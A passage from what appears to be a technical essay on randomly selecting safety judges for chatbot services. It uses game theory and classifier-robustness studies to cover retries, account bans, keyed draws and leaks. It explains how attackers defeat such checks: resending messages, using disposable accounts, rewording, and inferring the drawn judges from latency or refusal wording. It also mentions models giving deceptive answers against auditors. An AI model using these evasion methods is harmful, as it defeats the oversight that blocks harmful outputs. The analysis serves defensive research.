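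A larger panel doesn't solve the problem by itself. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that an enormous number of possible random choices may not make attacks much harder, because an input that works against a moderate number of them often works against the rest.

### When the average is the right measure

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may make *N* attempts, but say they are studying expected accuracy instead. This measures a classifier's average performance over a long period, which is what some defenders care about.

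Spam filtering is the clearest case where the average is appropriate. A spammer gains a little from each message that arrives, and resending a message gives the recipient at most one more unwanted e-mail. If the filter stops 70% of a million messages, it prevents about 70% of the harm. The average is also appropriate when an attacker has only one attempt, for instance because a failed attempt leads to arrest, or when many unconnected people each try once and give up.

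The success rate per attempt is the wrong measure when a single success gives the attacker everything they want. Someone who gets working instructions for a weapon can keep them and pass them on, so the earlier refusals prevented nothing. Suppose 1,000 people a day send a service harmful requests that each have a 30% chance of passing. If each person tries once, about 300 get an answer. If they all keep trying until they succeed, all 1,000 get one, and the service handles about 3,300 requests instead of 1,000. A service that faces both one-time and persistent attackers needs to measure the success rate after one attempt and after many.

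### Account bans

A service can limit the number of attempts by closing accounts. If an account closes at its *b*-th flag, an attacker who keeps resending a message has *b* chances to get it through, so *b* replaces *N* in the formula:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*b*.

For *p* = 0.3 and *b* = 3, this gives a 0.66 chance of success per account. Closing accounts at the first flag would lower it to 0.30. An attacker who continues after a success gets an average of *bp*/(1 − *p*) answers before the ban, or about 1.3 here.

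Stricter bans also catch harmless users. With a 1.99% false alarm rate and independent flags, banning accounts at the third flag would remove nearly a third of harmless users within 100 requests. Defences for image classifiers have the same problem. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) notes that an earlier defence could not ban accounts after fewer queries without a drastic rise in false positives.

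*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced that defence. It stores each account's recent images and closes the account when a new image is too similar to earlier ones, as happens when someone adjusts an image step by step. The researchers measured how much effort an attack took by the number of accounts it used up. On CIFAR-10, two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but they set off an average of 288 and 6,377 detections. By 2023, better attacks needed as few as two or three accounts.

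An attacker can get more attempts by opening new accounts. With *k* accounts, the exponent becomes *bk*, so using three accounts with three flags each, instead of one, raises the success rate from 66% to 96%. *Blacklight* (2020), another defence for image classifiers, assumes that a banned attacker will continue from a different account or internet address and keep any progress already made.

Well-funded groups can get large numbers of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models for training other models. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The campaigns collected ordinary answers, but the same accounts could be used to seek harmful ones. If each account is allowed three flags, 20,000 accounts give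 an attacker 60,000 failed attempts. A message with a one in 10,000 chance of getting through on each attempt would then have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Bans therefore work best when *p* is low and accounts are expensive. If accounts are banned at their third flag, an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts needs about 34 accounts on average, while one that succeeds on 30% needs one or two.

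### Drawing per request, per user or by key

The service can also prevent a resent message from getting a new draw. It can draw a pair of judges when a user opens an account and keep that pair for the user, or it can calculate the draw from the message text with a secret key.

The second method uses a pseudorandom function, a standard tool in cryptography. As *OnePath* (2024) sets out in its definition, no efficient program without the key can tell the function's outputs from random ones, even after seeing its outputs for many chosen inputs. The same message always produces the same draw, but changing a single character produces an unrelated one. Here is how the three methods compare for an attack that some pairs miss and others catch:

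| | New draw for each request | One draw per user | Draw from key and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resending the message | A new chance | The same result | The same result |
| Rewording it | A new chance | Helps if the new version fools that user's pair | A new chance |
| Opening a new account | Resets the flag count | A new draw | Resets the flag count |
| Harmless user who asks again | May get a different verdict | Gets the same verdict | Gets the same verdict unless the wording changes |

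If the system draws judges once per user, a message that A, B and C miss gets through on 30% of accounts. Resending it on the other accounts never works, so the success rate per account falls from 66% to 30% when the limit is three flags. But on the accounts where the message gets through, it does so every time and never causes a flag. The attacker can open accounts until one has a pair drawn from A, B and C, then use that account for every request the same disguise fits.

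Keeping the same pair for each user also lets an attacker learn more from each refusal. Suppose the attacker has a second message that only C, D and E miss. If the first message fails, the user's pair is not AB, AC or BC, and the second message gets past three of the remaining seven pairs. At least one of the two messages gets through on 60% of accounts, compared with 51% if the service draws a new pair for each message.

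*An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) studies image classifiers where each installation of a defence has its own random seed, and counts the attacks that fool at least a chosen share of installations. A service that draws judges separately for each user could likewise count the accounts vulnerable to each attack.

With keyed draws, resending the same message doesn't help an attacker, even from a new account, as long as all accounts share one key. But rewording the message can change the draw, and even an extra space is enough. The service can remove spaces and ignore capitalization before applying the key, but it can't remove every change that leaves the meaning intact. An attacker with enough variants therefore has the same chances as with fresh draws. A message that gets through will work for everyone until the service changes the key, so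 attackers can share it. Including the account number in the calculation would prevent sharing, but each new account would then give an attacker a new draw.

The key must also stay secret, because attackers who obtain it can predict every draw, as they could with a publicly known formula. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a secret key for image classifiers but says that keeping one secret may not be easy.

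Fresh draws give harmless users the least consistent answers. Someone who asks the earlier question about bleach ten times over a year will almost certainly be refused at least once, because a random pair refuses it 40% of the time. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a defence for image classifiers, rejects fresh randomness partly because inconsistent answers to the same input are generally undesirable. Ahmadi and colleagues also want the same input to get the same label every time when decisions are critical.

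Reusing the same draw makes some errors permanent. With per-user draws, 40% of users never get an answer about bleach and the other 60% always do. With keyed draws, certain wordings fail for everyone. *ADS-C* (2026), a method for protecting classifiers from copying, accepts such errors because an attacker could average out fresh randomness by asking repeatedly. A chatbot service could accept them too if it let users appeal, since asking again would no longer help.

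### Learning from refusals

Repeated attempts give the attacker more chances at the same odds, but an attacker who uses earlier verdicts to write a better message also improves those odds. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, cite evidence of this from malware, where attackers upload programs to public scanning sites and keep changing them until the scanners no longer flag them.

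Vorobeychik and Li prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a fixed classifier from examples, an attacker who sees enough of its verdicts can efficiently copy it. The defender uses a learning algorithm to choose a rule from some family, such as linear spam filters. The attacker can collect messages along with the filter's verdicts and run the same kind of algorithm on them. Because the filter itself belongs to the family, the algorithm can find a rule that matches it as closely as the attacker likes.

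If the defender chooses classifiers at random, an attacker can't copy the defense perfectly with a single rule. When a coin toss decides between two classifiers, the attacker's error is Δ/2, where Δ is again the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree. But accurate classifiers can't disagree often. If each is wrong on 5% of inputs, they disagree on at most 10%, so the attacker's error is at most 5%.

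In experiments with e-mails from the company Enron, Vorobeychik and Li trained two spam filters on separate sets of features and chose between them at random. This made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the filters learned from more e-mails and became more alike.

They then model a targeted attack in which an attacker with the copy picks one of the two classifiers and finds an input that fools it. The same input fools the other classifier with probability 1 − Δ. The defender's best strategy is to choose between the classifiers with equal probability, which limits the attacker's success rate to 1 − Δ/2. That is still 95% when Δ is 10%. If the attacker can find an input that fools both classifiers, the attack always succeeds. Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs without selecting particular ones, the defender usually does best by always using the more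 accurate classifier.

The 95% figure may be too pessimistic for safety judges because it assumes that two classifiers disagree about attacks as rarely as about ordinary inputs. Two judges could agree on nearly all everyday requests and still miss different disguised harmful ones. A service would have to measure how often its judges disagree about attacks.

Vorobeychik and Li's limit also applies only to an attacker who looks for one rule that matches the verdicts. An attacker can instead resend each message to estimate how often it passes. With random pairs from five judges, that rate shows how many judges the message fools. It passes 10% of the time if it fools two, 30% for three, 60% for four and 100% for all five, so the attacker can tell whether a change to the message has helped. Under the any-flag rule, a full panel with fixed verdicts doesn't reveal this progress, because it blocks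 every version of the message until one gets past all five judges.

An attacker needs a few dozen tries with each message to reliably tell a 30% chance of passing from a 60% chance. Forty tries at 30% produce about 28 flags, so if accounts close at the third flag, testing the weaker message alone uses up about ten accounts. Bans therefore slow an attacker who is still comparing messages more than one who already has a good message and only needs luck. Per-user and keyed draws also prevent an attacker from estimating these chances by simply resending a message, though rewording it or using new accounts can partly restore that ability.

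### When the draw leaks

The service's response can reveal which judges checked a request, as well as their verdict. In the latency example with five judges, suppose the service replies as soon as both drawn judges have finished. A reply after 80 ms then means that it used the two fastest judges, and a reply after 400 ms means that the slowest was in the pair. This is harder to infer when the service also spends time writing an answer, but it is clear from an immediate refusal. Refusals that differ in wording can also reveal which judge objected.

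If the system draws a new pair of judges for each request, an attacker who learns which pair checked one request can't use that to predict the next pair. But the attacker can sort past verdicts by the judges that produced them and study each group separately, which undermines the protection in Vorobeychik and Li's theorem. A leak does more damage if the system draws one pair per user, because the attacker then knows which pair will check every later message from that account.

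A leak before the attacker commits to an attack is worse still. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, calculate its effect in a model of physical security with two guards and four targets. Without a leak, the defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each, for an average payoff of 0. If the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard, and the guards always cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, the attacker can work out where both guards are, and the defender's payoff falls to −4/3. If the defender uses a wider mix of pairs but guards each target as often as before, the payoff with the same leak is −8/9.

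The best plan against this leak is to always guard target 1 and randomise only the second guard, which gives a payoff of −1/3. The attacker then learns nothing from seeing a guard at target 1. The equivalent for safety judges is to run the slow judge on every request and draw only the others at random, so every check would take 400 ms. Holding all replies until 400 ms would hide the draw equally well, but either solution loses the shorter average wait of random pairs. Using the same wording for every refusal adds no delay, though harmless users get less explanation.

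If a service bans an account immediately after detecting an attack, the attacker can also learn which message gave them away. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing the account. This works when the service can detect an attack silently, but it hides less when the service refuses the message, because the attacker already knows from the refusal that a judge flagged it.

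## False alarms, penalties and announcing the odds

An account ban gives an attacker something to lose from a failed attempt. The selection game leaves bans out, because its only payoff is the attacker's success rate. It also leaves out the computation that checks use and the false alarms they raise. When all of these are included, the game is no longer zero-sum, because a false alarm doesn't help the attacker and a ban may hurt the attacker more than it helps the service. The best odds for choosing each judge then depend on what each side has to lose, and sometimes on whether the service announces those odds.

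Computation and false alarms are easy to add to the model. Let *f*(*S*) be the service's average loss per request from both when it draws *S*, in the same units as successful attacks. The service can then minimise *v* + Σ *q*(*S*) *f*(*S*) instead of *v*, under the same constraints. The attacker can't influence the extra term, so it doesn't change which attack is best against given odds. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* uses the same reasoning to turn a game with false alarms into an equivalent zero-sum one. A penalty changes the game more, because the attacker may prefer not to attack.

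### The inspection game

The standard model of this choice is the inspection game. An early version, from 1962, dealt with inspections under arms control agreements. In the version used here, a service runs a cheap judge on every request and can add a thorough check, such as the full panel. A user with an attack that fools the cheap judge, but never the thorough check, decides whether to send it. The user gains *V* if the attack gets through and loses *P* if it is caught. The thorough check costs the service *c*, and a successful attack causes it a larger loss, *H*.

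| | User attacks | User does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Service checks | Service loses *c*, user loses *P* | Service loses *c*, user gets 0 |
| Service does not check | Service loses *H*, user gains *V* | Both get 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the service always checks, the user does better not to attack. The checks then find no attacks, so the service does better to stop checking, which makes attacking worthwhile again.

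Let *q* be the probability of a check. An attack earns the user an average of

(1 − *q*)*V* − *qP* = *V* − *q*(*V* + *P*),

which is zero when *q* = *V*/(*V* + *P*). If a successful attack is worth 10 and the penalty is 40, this deterrence threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. The user gains on average from attacking if the service checks less than 20% of requests, and loses if it checks more.

The service's payoffs determine the attack rate at equilibrium. If a share *a* of requests are attacks, a check costs *c* and skipping it costs *aH* on average. These are equal when *a* = *c*/*H*, the cost of the check divided by the harm it prevents. With a cost of 1 and a harm of 50, the attack rate is 2%. Each side's rate therefore depends only on the other side's payoffs.

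Retrying doesn't change the threshold as long as every failure brings the full penalty. At a 20% check rate, an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds fails 0.25 times on average. The expected penalty is 0.25 × 40 = 10, which cancels the gain.

The service has to check more requests if the check is weaker or the penalty is smaller. If the thorough check catches only half of attacks, the service has to check 40% of requests to deter the same user. If the penalty is only 1, because a banned user can easily open another account, it has to check 10/11 of requests, or 91%, even with a perfect check. If the check is that weak and the penalty that small, even checking every request won't deter the user. Low check rates therefore deter people who would lose a valuable account or face prosecution, but not an attacker with thousands of disposable accounts.

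False alarms add to the loss from running a check, but only on harmless requests. If a check uses computation worth *k* and its false alarms cause an average loss of *f* per harmless request, the equilibrium attack rate becomes (*k* + *f*)/(*H* + *f*). For *k* = 0.2, *f* = 0.8 and *H* = 50, this is 1.97%, almost the same as before.

### Why higher penalties may not reduce attacks

Raising the penalty doesn't reduce attacks at the equilibrium of the inspection game. The table keeps *V* = 10, *c* = 1 and *H* = 50.

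| Penalty | Requests checked | Requests that are attacks | Requests that are successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 20% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 90 | 10% | 2% | 1.8% |

The higher penalty first makes attacks less attractive. With fewer attacks, the service has less reason to check, and as it checks less, attacks become attractive again. The attack rate returns to 2%, but more attacks get through because the service checks fewer requests. The service's total cost stays at 1 per request. With a penalty of 40, it spends 0.2 on checks and loses 0.8 to attacks. With a penalty of 90, it spends 0.1 and loses 0.9.

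Lowering the attack rate requires a change on the service's side. Halving the cost of a check cuts the attack rate from 2% to 1%. So does doubling the harm the service suffers from each successful attack, for example by fining the service for harmful answers.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to training language models. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to examine each answer. The solver gets some reward for a persuasive but wrong answer and a lower reward if the auditor exposes it. Unlike the attacker above, the solver keeps the benefit even when caught, so the audit rate at equilibrium is the benefit divided by the penalty, or 10/40 with the earlier numbers instead of 10/50. The formula for the rate of wrong answers has the same form as the one with false alarms and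 depends only on the auditor's rewards. A larger penalty for the solver therefore weakens the auditor's incentive to look.

Agarwal and colleagues also point out that models that learn gradually don't necessarily settle at this equilibrium. They change the rewards during training, using a bandit algorithm that picks one of eight sets of rewards for each stage and favours those that have worked well. In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote code or declined to, and a second model tried to write a test that the code would fail. The share of problems with a wrong solution fell from 62% to 29%, while with fixed rewards it stayed at about 60%. They trained each version only once. On a separate set of coding problems, wrong solutions fell to 57%, compared with 84% under a simple fixed reward, but the model declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall. The experiment compares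 changing rewards with fixed ones, so it doesn't directly test the effect of higher penalties.

The solver and the auditor are both being trained, whereas a company chooses how often its judges run. The same pressure can still arise if managers see few attacks in the logs and cut the budget for checks.

### Announcing the odds

Higher penalties fail to reduce attacks only because the service adjusts its check rate to the number of attacks. If it instead announces that it will check 21% of requests and keeps to that rate, an attack loses the user 0.5 on average, so the user doesn't attack. The service loses 0.21 per request to checking and nothing to attacks, compared with a total loss of 1 at the equilibrium without an announcement. A higher penalty then lets the service deter attacks with fewer checks. With a penalty of 90, it needs to check only slightly more than 10% of requests.

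A service that announces its rate of thorough checks is playing a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing. The announcement works only if attackers believe it. Once they stop attacking, the thorough checks find nothing, and the service could save money by secretly dropping them. An outside auditor could make the announcement more credible by confirming the check rate from the service's records.

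In a zero-sum selection game, announcing the odds neither helps nor hurts a service that already uses the best odds. Announcing them can help when there is a penalty, because the attacker then has an alternative that is better for the service.

Security agencies use Stackelberg games to plan patrols. The defender has too few patrols to cover every target, so it commits to odds of covering each one. The attacker observes the odds and picks a target. Each side's payoff depends on which target is attacked and whether a patrol covers it. Besides the ARMOR program at Los Angeles airport, Kim and colleagues list the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service among the users, and cite savings of more than $100 million for the US government. MTDeep, a defence that chooses among image classifiers at random, also sets its odds with a Stackelberg game.

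Safety judges could use the same approach with topics as targets. With a penalty of 40, a service has to check 20% of requests on a topic where a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker, and 50% where it is worth 40. Kim and colleagues propose something similar for testing models before release, with human experts and weaker language models as the patrols and fields such as coding, medicine and law as the targets. Coding errors may be more frequent, but medical errors can do far more harm, so medicine may need more reviewers.

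The main obstacle is estimating the payoffs. Airport police can roughly estimate the damage at each terminal, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to estimate the harm from rare failures of a language model. They also note that different kinds of reviewers make different errors, and that inferring attackers' goals from a limited number of recorded attacks remains difficult.

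### Leaving a margin

The example uses 21%, slightly above the exact threshold of 20%, because at exactly 20% the user is indifferent between attacking and not attacking. If the user holds back, the service loses 0.2. If the user attacks, the service also loses 50 on four attacks out of five, for an average loss of 40.2. The usual solution concept, strong Stackelberg equilibrium, gives 20% because it assumes that the follower (here, the user) breaks ties in favour of the leader (the service).

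Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this problem is common. They call the leader's best commitment unstable if the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. In games with finitely many choices and fixed follower payoffs, the leader has exactly one best commitment for almost every set of leader payoffs, and it is either a pure strategy or an unstable mixed strategy. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero if the leader's payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution. If the follower's payoffs also vary in this way, the best commitment is almost always either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

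They also show that a tie is unlikely to put only a tiny amount at stake. When the leader's payoffs are spread evenly between −*W* and *W*, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the tie puts at most Δ at stake is no more than a constant times Δ/*W*.

The theorem doesn't show that the leader should avoid randomising. Bulinski and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in almost all games, the leader can get as close as it likes to the best payoff without relying on ties. Checking 21% of requests does this, and lowers the leader's payoff by 0.01 per request. A wider margin also protects against errors in the estimated payoffs. If a successful attack is worth 12 to the attacker instead of 10, the threshold rises to 23%, and checking 21% of requests no longer deters attacks. Checking 25% deters attacks worth up to about 13.

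Selection odds from the zero-sum linear program don't have this problem, even when they are mixed. Bulinski and colleagues note that every strong Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable. Two attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the service, so the attacker's choice between them doesn't matter to the service. This remains true when the service adds its own penalties for computation and false alarms, because those penalties are the same whichever attack it faces. Instability can arise when the two sides value the outcomes differently, for instance because a ban hurts only the attacker, or because two topics are equally attractive to attackers but one would do far more harm.

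### Publishing the odds without the schedule

A service that announces its odds still has to keep each draw secret. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate what happens when it doesn't. A company reports a figure about its system to an auditor in each of 12 rounds, and the auditor examines four of those rounds, picked at random. The company knows how the auditor picks the rounds and, in one version, also knows which four the auditor has picked.

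| What the company knows and does | Simulations in which the auditor detects it | Average number of rounds before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the four rounds and inflates the figure in the other eight | None | Never |
| Doesn't know the rounds and inflates the figure every time | All 30 | 1.3 |
| Doesn't know the rounds, guesses four and inflates the figure in the other eight | All 30 | 2.1 |

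The first row follows from the set-up, because the company is honest whenever the auditor looks. In the third row, the company can escape only by guessing all four rounds correctly, a 1 in 495 chance. For safety judges, the equivalent is a service that publishes its selection odds but also reveals the coming week's draws.

The benchmark has no payoffs, so it can't show how a company would respond to the risk of detection. A company that inflates every report keeps doing so after the auditor catches it, and in the unaudited rounds it misreports as much as the company that knows the schedule. Keeping the schedule secret lets the auditor catch misreporting in this simulation, but deterring it would also require a penalty.

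### Randomising the threshold

Instead of choosing among judges, a service can use one judge and randomly vary how strict it is. If we ignore false alarms, this is no better than always using the strictest threshold, as explained earlier. But it can give the same protection with fewer false alarms when getting past the strictest threshold forces the attacker to accept a less useful response.

Suppose an attacker can ask for complete instructions, worth 10, or a vague outline, worth 4. The lax threshold lets both requests through, while the strict one flags only the request for instructions, and an attacker who is caught loses 2. If the service uses the strict threshold with probability *s*, asking for instructions is worth an average of 10(1 − *s*) − 2*s* = 10 − 12*s*. This falls below 4 once *s* is above one half. By being strict slightly more than half the time, the service can make the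 attacker settle for the outline every time, with fewer false alarms than if it were always strict.

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) analyses this game for network intrusion detection. In its running example, an attacker tries passwords on a server. Trying more passwords per second improves the attacker's chance of getting in, but the defender investigates anyone above a certain rate. If the defender always uses the same limit, the attacker stays just below it. A strict limit catches slower attacks but also produces false alarms from users who have forgotten their passwords.

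The calculation of the best odds used detectors' measured rates of false alarms and missed attacks, but assumed the costs and the attacker's behaviour. Compared with the best fixed threshold, random thresholds lowered the defender's expected cost by 5% to 20%, averaging 15%, when the defender committed to the odds first. When both sides chose at the same time, the reduction was 0.5% to 14%, averaging 9%. In one case, the defender spent 54% of the time at the threshold that was best for ordinary traffic and 13.5% at a very strict one. The attacker responded with less than half the intensity it would have used against the best fixed threshold.

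Two thresholds were enough to get much of the benefit. Lisý and colleagues also varied the penalty in the two-threshold version. When the defender committed to its odds in advance, a higher penalty lowered the defender's loss and the odds of using the strict threshold, as in the inspection game with announced odds. In some games, the exact optimum needs infinitely many thresholds, but the researchers prove that a modest number can come close.

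Varying the threshold on a judge's usual suspicion score may be the wrong choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* proves that a defender free to use any rule for flagging behaviour loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward. Each such rule flags every action that would give an attacker at least a certain reward. A safety judge would then rank requests by how useful the answer would be to an attacker, even if a harmless user might ask the same thing.

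The paper also derives the odds for each threshold. The attacker keeps the reward *r* even if caught, but pays a detection cost *D*. To make the attacker indifferent between two neighbouring rewards, the chance of detection has to rise by the difference between them divided by *D*. That increase is the probability of using the higher reward as the threshold. Suppose the possible rewards are 2, 4, 7 and 8 and *D* is 10. The service could use these odds if false alarms are costly enough that it never flags the lowest reward:

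| Reward | Probability of using it as the threshold | Chance of detection | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 |

In the remaining 40% of cases, the service flags nothing. The formula applies to thresholds in the middle of the mix. The share of attackers and the harm from false alarms determine where the mix starts and how often the service flags nothing. Among actions that are detected only some of the time, the attacker imitates harmless users by choosing each action in proportion to how often they take it.

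These odds assume that the attacker keeps the reward even after being caught, which limits where they apply. The paper says malicious apps fit this assumption, because they make money before a store removes them, but blocked spam doesn't, because the recipient never sees it. A judge that stops a harmful answer before the user reads it is like a spam filter, so the odds fit better when the service reviews finished conversations and then bans accounts.

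### When a defence is worth its cost

All these games assume that enough people want to attack. If too few do, the service may do better without the extra defence. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) examine this choice for image classifiers in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*. At the time, every defence they knew of made classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, reduced the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%.

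They measure how many images a classifier gets right overall when a share ρ of them are attacks:

(1 − ρ) × accuracy on unaltered images + ρ × accuracy on attacked images.

If a defence loses *d* points on unaltered images and gains *g* on attacked ones, it is worth using only when ρ, the share of images that are attacked, is larger than *d*/(*d* + *g*). For the CIFAR-10 network, the break-even share was about 17%. Most research had tested classifiers on only unaltered images or only attacked ones, which hides this trade-off. Samsinger and colleagues conclude that the largest share of inputs an attacker can alter may be the most important factor in deciding whether to use a defence.

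The 17% threshold gives every mistake equal weight. For safety judges, one successful attack may do much more harm than one refusal of an innocent question. In the earlier example of adding a random second judge, that judge wrongly refused nearly 250 requests for each attack it stopped. If we ignore the added delay and computation, the second judge is worth adding only if a successful attack is at least about 250 times as harmful as a wrong refusal.

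Deterrence makes checking worthwhile at a lower share of would-be attackers. In the inspection game, a thorough check costs 1 and prevents a harm of 50, so a service that only reacts to attacks has no reason to check if fewer than 2% of requests come from people who would attack. A service that announces a check rate just above 20% spends about 0.2 per request and deters every attack, which is worthwhile once would-be attackers send more than 0.4% of requests. In practice, though, neither side knows how many inputs an attacker can influence, as Samsinger and colleagues point out. A service can estimate the share of attacks by reviewing a random sample of its traffic, but if its checks already deter people, the sample won't show how many would attack without them.

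## Experiments with image, spam and malware classifiers

Most tests of random selection have used image classifiers, and a few have used spam filters or malware detectors. None of the tests described here involves a language model, and nearly all date from 2016 to 2023. An early defence seemed to gain a lot from random selection until researchers attacked it with a better method. A later defence gained less but kept that gain under the same attack.

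### Random weights for spam and malware

Rota Bulò and colleagues randomised the weights of one classifier instead of choosing randomly between several classifiers. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, such as a score for how suspicious a word is, and flags an item if the total is high enough. In their randomised prediction game, the classifier draws its weights from a bell-shaped distribution and the attacker draws changes to the malicious items from another. Training looks for an equilibrium between the classifier and the attacker.

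They tried this on three tasks. The first was telling apart handwritten digits, 1 from 3 and 6 from 7. The second was finding spam in samples from a public collection of 75,419 e-mails, based on which of 1,000 words each e-mail contained. The third was finding malware among about 12,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, based on 114 keywords that mark embedded objects.

The simulated attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier but could make only a limited number of changes. Against the spam filter, it added or removed the words with the largest weights. Against the malware detector, it could only add keywords, because removing an object might break the malware.

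The researchers compared their randomised classifier with a standard linear one and with two others designed to resist attack. InvarSVM trains against the worst changes an attacker could make, and NashSVM comes from a similar game without randomness. They set each classifier to flag 1% of legitimate items and measured how many attacks it caught as the attacker made more changes. The randomised classifier did about as well as NashSVM on one pair of digits and about as well as InvarSVM on the other. On spam and malware, the randomised classifier and InvarSVM resisted attacks better than the other two, although both caught slightly less unaltered malware in PDF files.

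InvarSVM uses no randomness, so a classifier can become more robust on these tasks without it. In the spam test, both of the better classifiers spread their weights more evenly over the words, which forced the attacker to change more words. The more even weights could explain the improvement even if the random draw contributed nothing.

### Switching between image networks

In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) tested a system closer to choosing safety judges at random. It randomly picks one of several networks to classify each image. For handwritten digits, they trained a convolutional network (CNN), a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN). They then built one attack against each network and measured how often each attack fooled all three.

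| Network drawn | Attack built against the CNN | Attack built against the MLP | Attack built against the HRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| MLP | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| HRNN | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |

The attack in the first column, built against the CNN, transfers strongly to the other networks. It fools the CNN on 88.4% of images and each of the others on about 64%. The highest rate in each row is that network's worst case, which is 88.4% for the CNN, 98.0% for the MLP and 90.4% for the HRNN. The CNN has the lowest worst-case rate, so it is the best single network.

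The Stackelberg solution draws the CNN 27.4% of the time, the MLP 6.1% and the HRNN 66.5%. Against these odds, the first attack succeeds on

0.274 × 88.4% + 0.061 × 63.6% + 0.665 × 64.3% = 70.8%

of images. The other two attacks also succeed on about 70.8%, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between them. With equal odds, the attacker's best choice would succeed on 75.5%.

The HRNN gets most of the probability even though one attack fools it 90% of the time. Moving one percentage point of probability from the HRNN to the CNN lowers that attack's success rate by 0.65 points and raises the success rate of the attack on the CNN by only 0.24 points, so a modest share for the CNN is enough to make the two rates equal. The MLP barely matters, because the best mix without it would still limit the attacker to a 71.3% success rate.

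The game also includes ordinary users, and the system weighs accuracy on their inputs against accuracy under attack, based on how often attacks occur. On unaltered digits, the CNN is right 99.1% of the time and the mix 98.8%. If all errors count equally, the payoffs imply that some random selection is worthwhile once about 1.6% of images are attacks.

In a second test, Sengupta and colleagues used six networks that sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Each attack was a single pattern that could be added to any photograph. Picking a network at random, with the best odds, gave 42% accuracy under attack, compared with 22% for the best single network. Those odds gave VGG-16 no chance of being picked, because its weaknesses largely matched those of its close relative VGG-19. An attack built against either one fooled the other about 73% of the time. Ordinary users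 would lose some accuracy, since the random mix was right on 91.7% of unaltered photographs, compared with 95.5% for the most accurate network.

A third test used digit networks that had already been through adversarial training. According to the paper's text, attacks fooled the mix about 24% of the time and the CNN alone 20% of the time. The best odds can't do worse than the best single network, so the 24% is probably for equal odds, which give 23.3% in the payoff table. Based on the same table, if the defender used the CNN about 60% of the time and the MLP otherwise, no listed attack would succeed more than 16% of the time. But the figures for the strongest attack come from only 20 images, too few to distinguish 16% from 20%.

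A larger limitation of all these results is that none of the attacks was designed to fool several networks at once. The attacker knows the networks and the odds, but has to pick from a list of attacks that each target one network.

### Attackers who don't know the defence

In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) measured how much the benefit of randomness depends on what the attacker knows. They randomised the image instead of the choice of network. Their defence adds a random amount to each pixel and then simplifies the image by using fewer colours or smoothing it. An earlier defence simplified images in the same way but without adding noise, so comparing the two isolates the effect of randomness.

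The first attacker in their tests knew the network but didn't know it had a defence. The table shows average accuracy across up to 11 attacks for each image dataset.

| Images and simplification | Attacked images, no noise | Attacked images, noise | Unaltered images, no noise | Unaltered images, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fewer colours | 20.6% | 49.2% | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 77.3% | 78.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% |
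| ImageNet, fewer colours | 30.6% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 68.1% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 57.0% |
| Digits, black and white only | 62.7% | 61.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Noise helped a lot where simplification alone had mostly failed, and changed little elsewhere. It made the network less accurate on unaltered photographs in all four cases. On ImageNet, the network scored 67.8% under attack with noise alone, so noise provided nearly all of the protection there.

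The second attacker knew everything about the defence except the random numbers it would draw, and defeated all three randomised defences in the study. Randomness only slowed the attack down. Without noise, the attacker needed fewer than 20 steps to make the network assign a probability of 0.8 to a chosen wrong label. Against the new defence with its noise doubled, it needed about 140 steps to reach 0.6 and had to alter the image more.

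Sharad and colleagues suggest that this delay may be enough when an attacker has little time or can make only small changes. It offers little protection against someone who has a copy of the system and can prepare an attack in advance. The large gains in the table apply to an attacker who isn't adaptive, so they provide little evidence about the selection game.

### A large gain that disappeared

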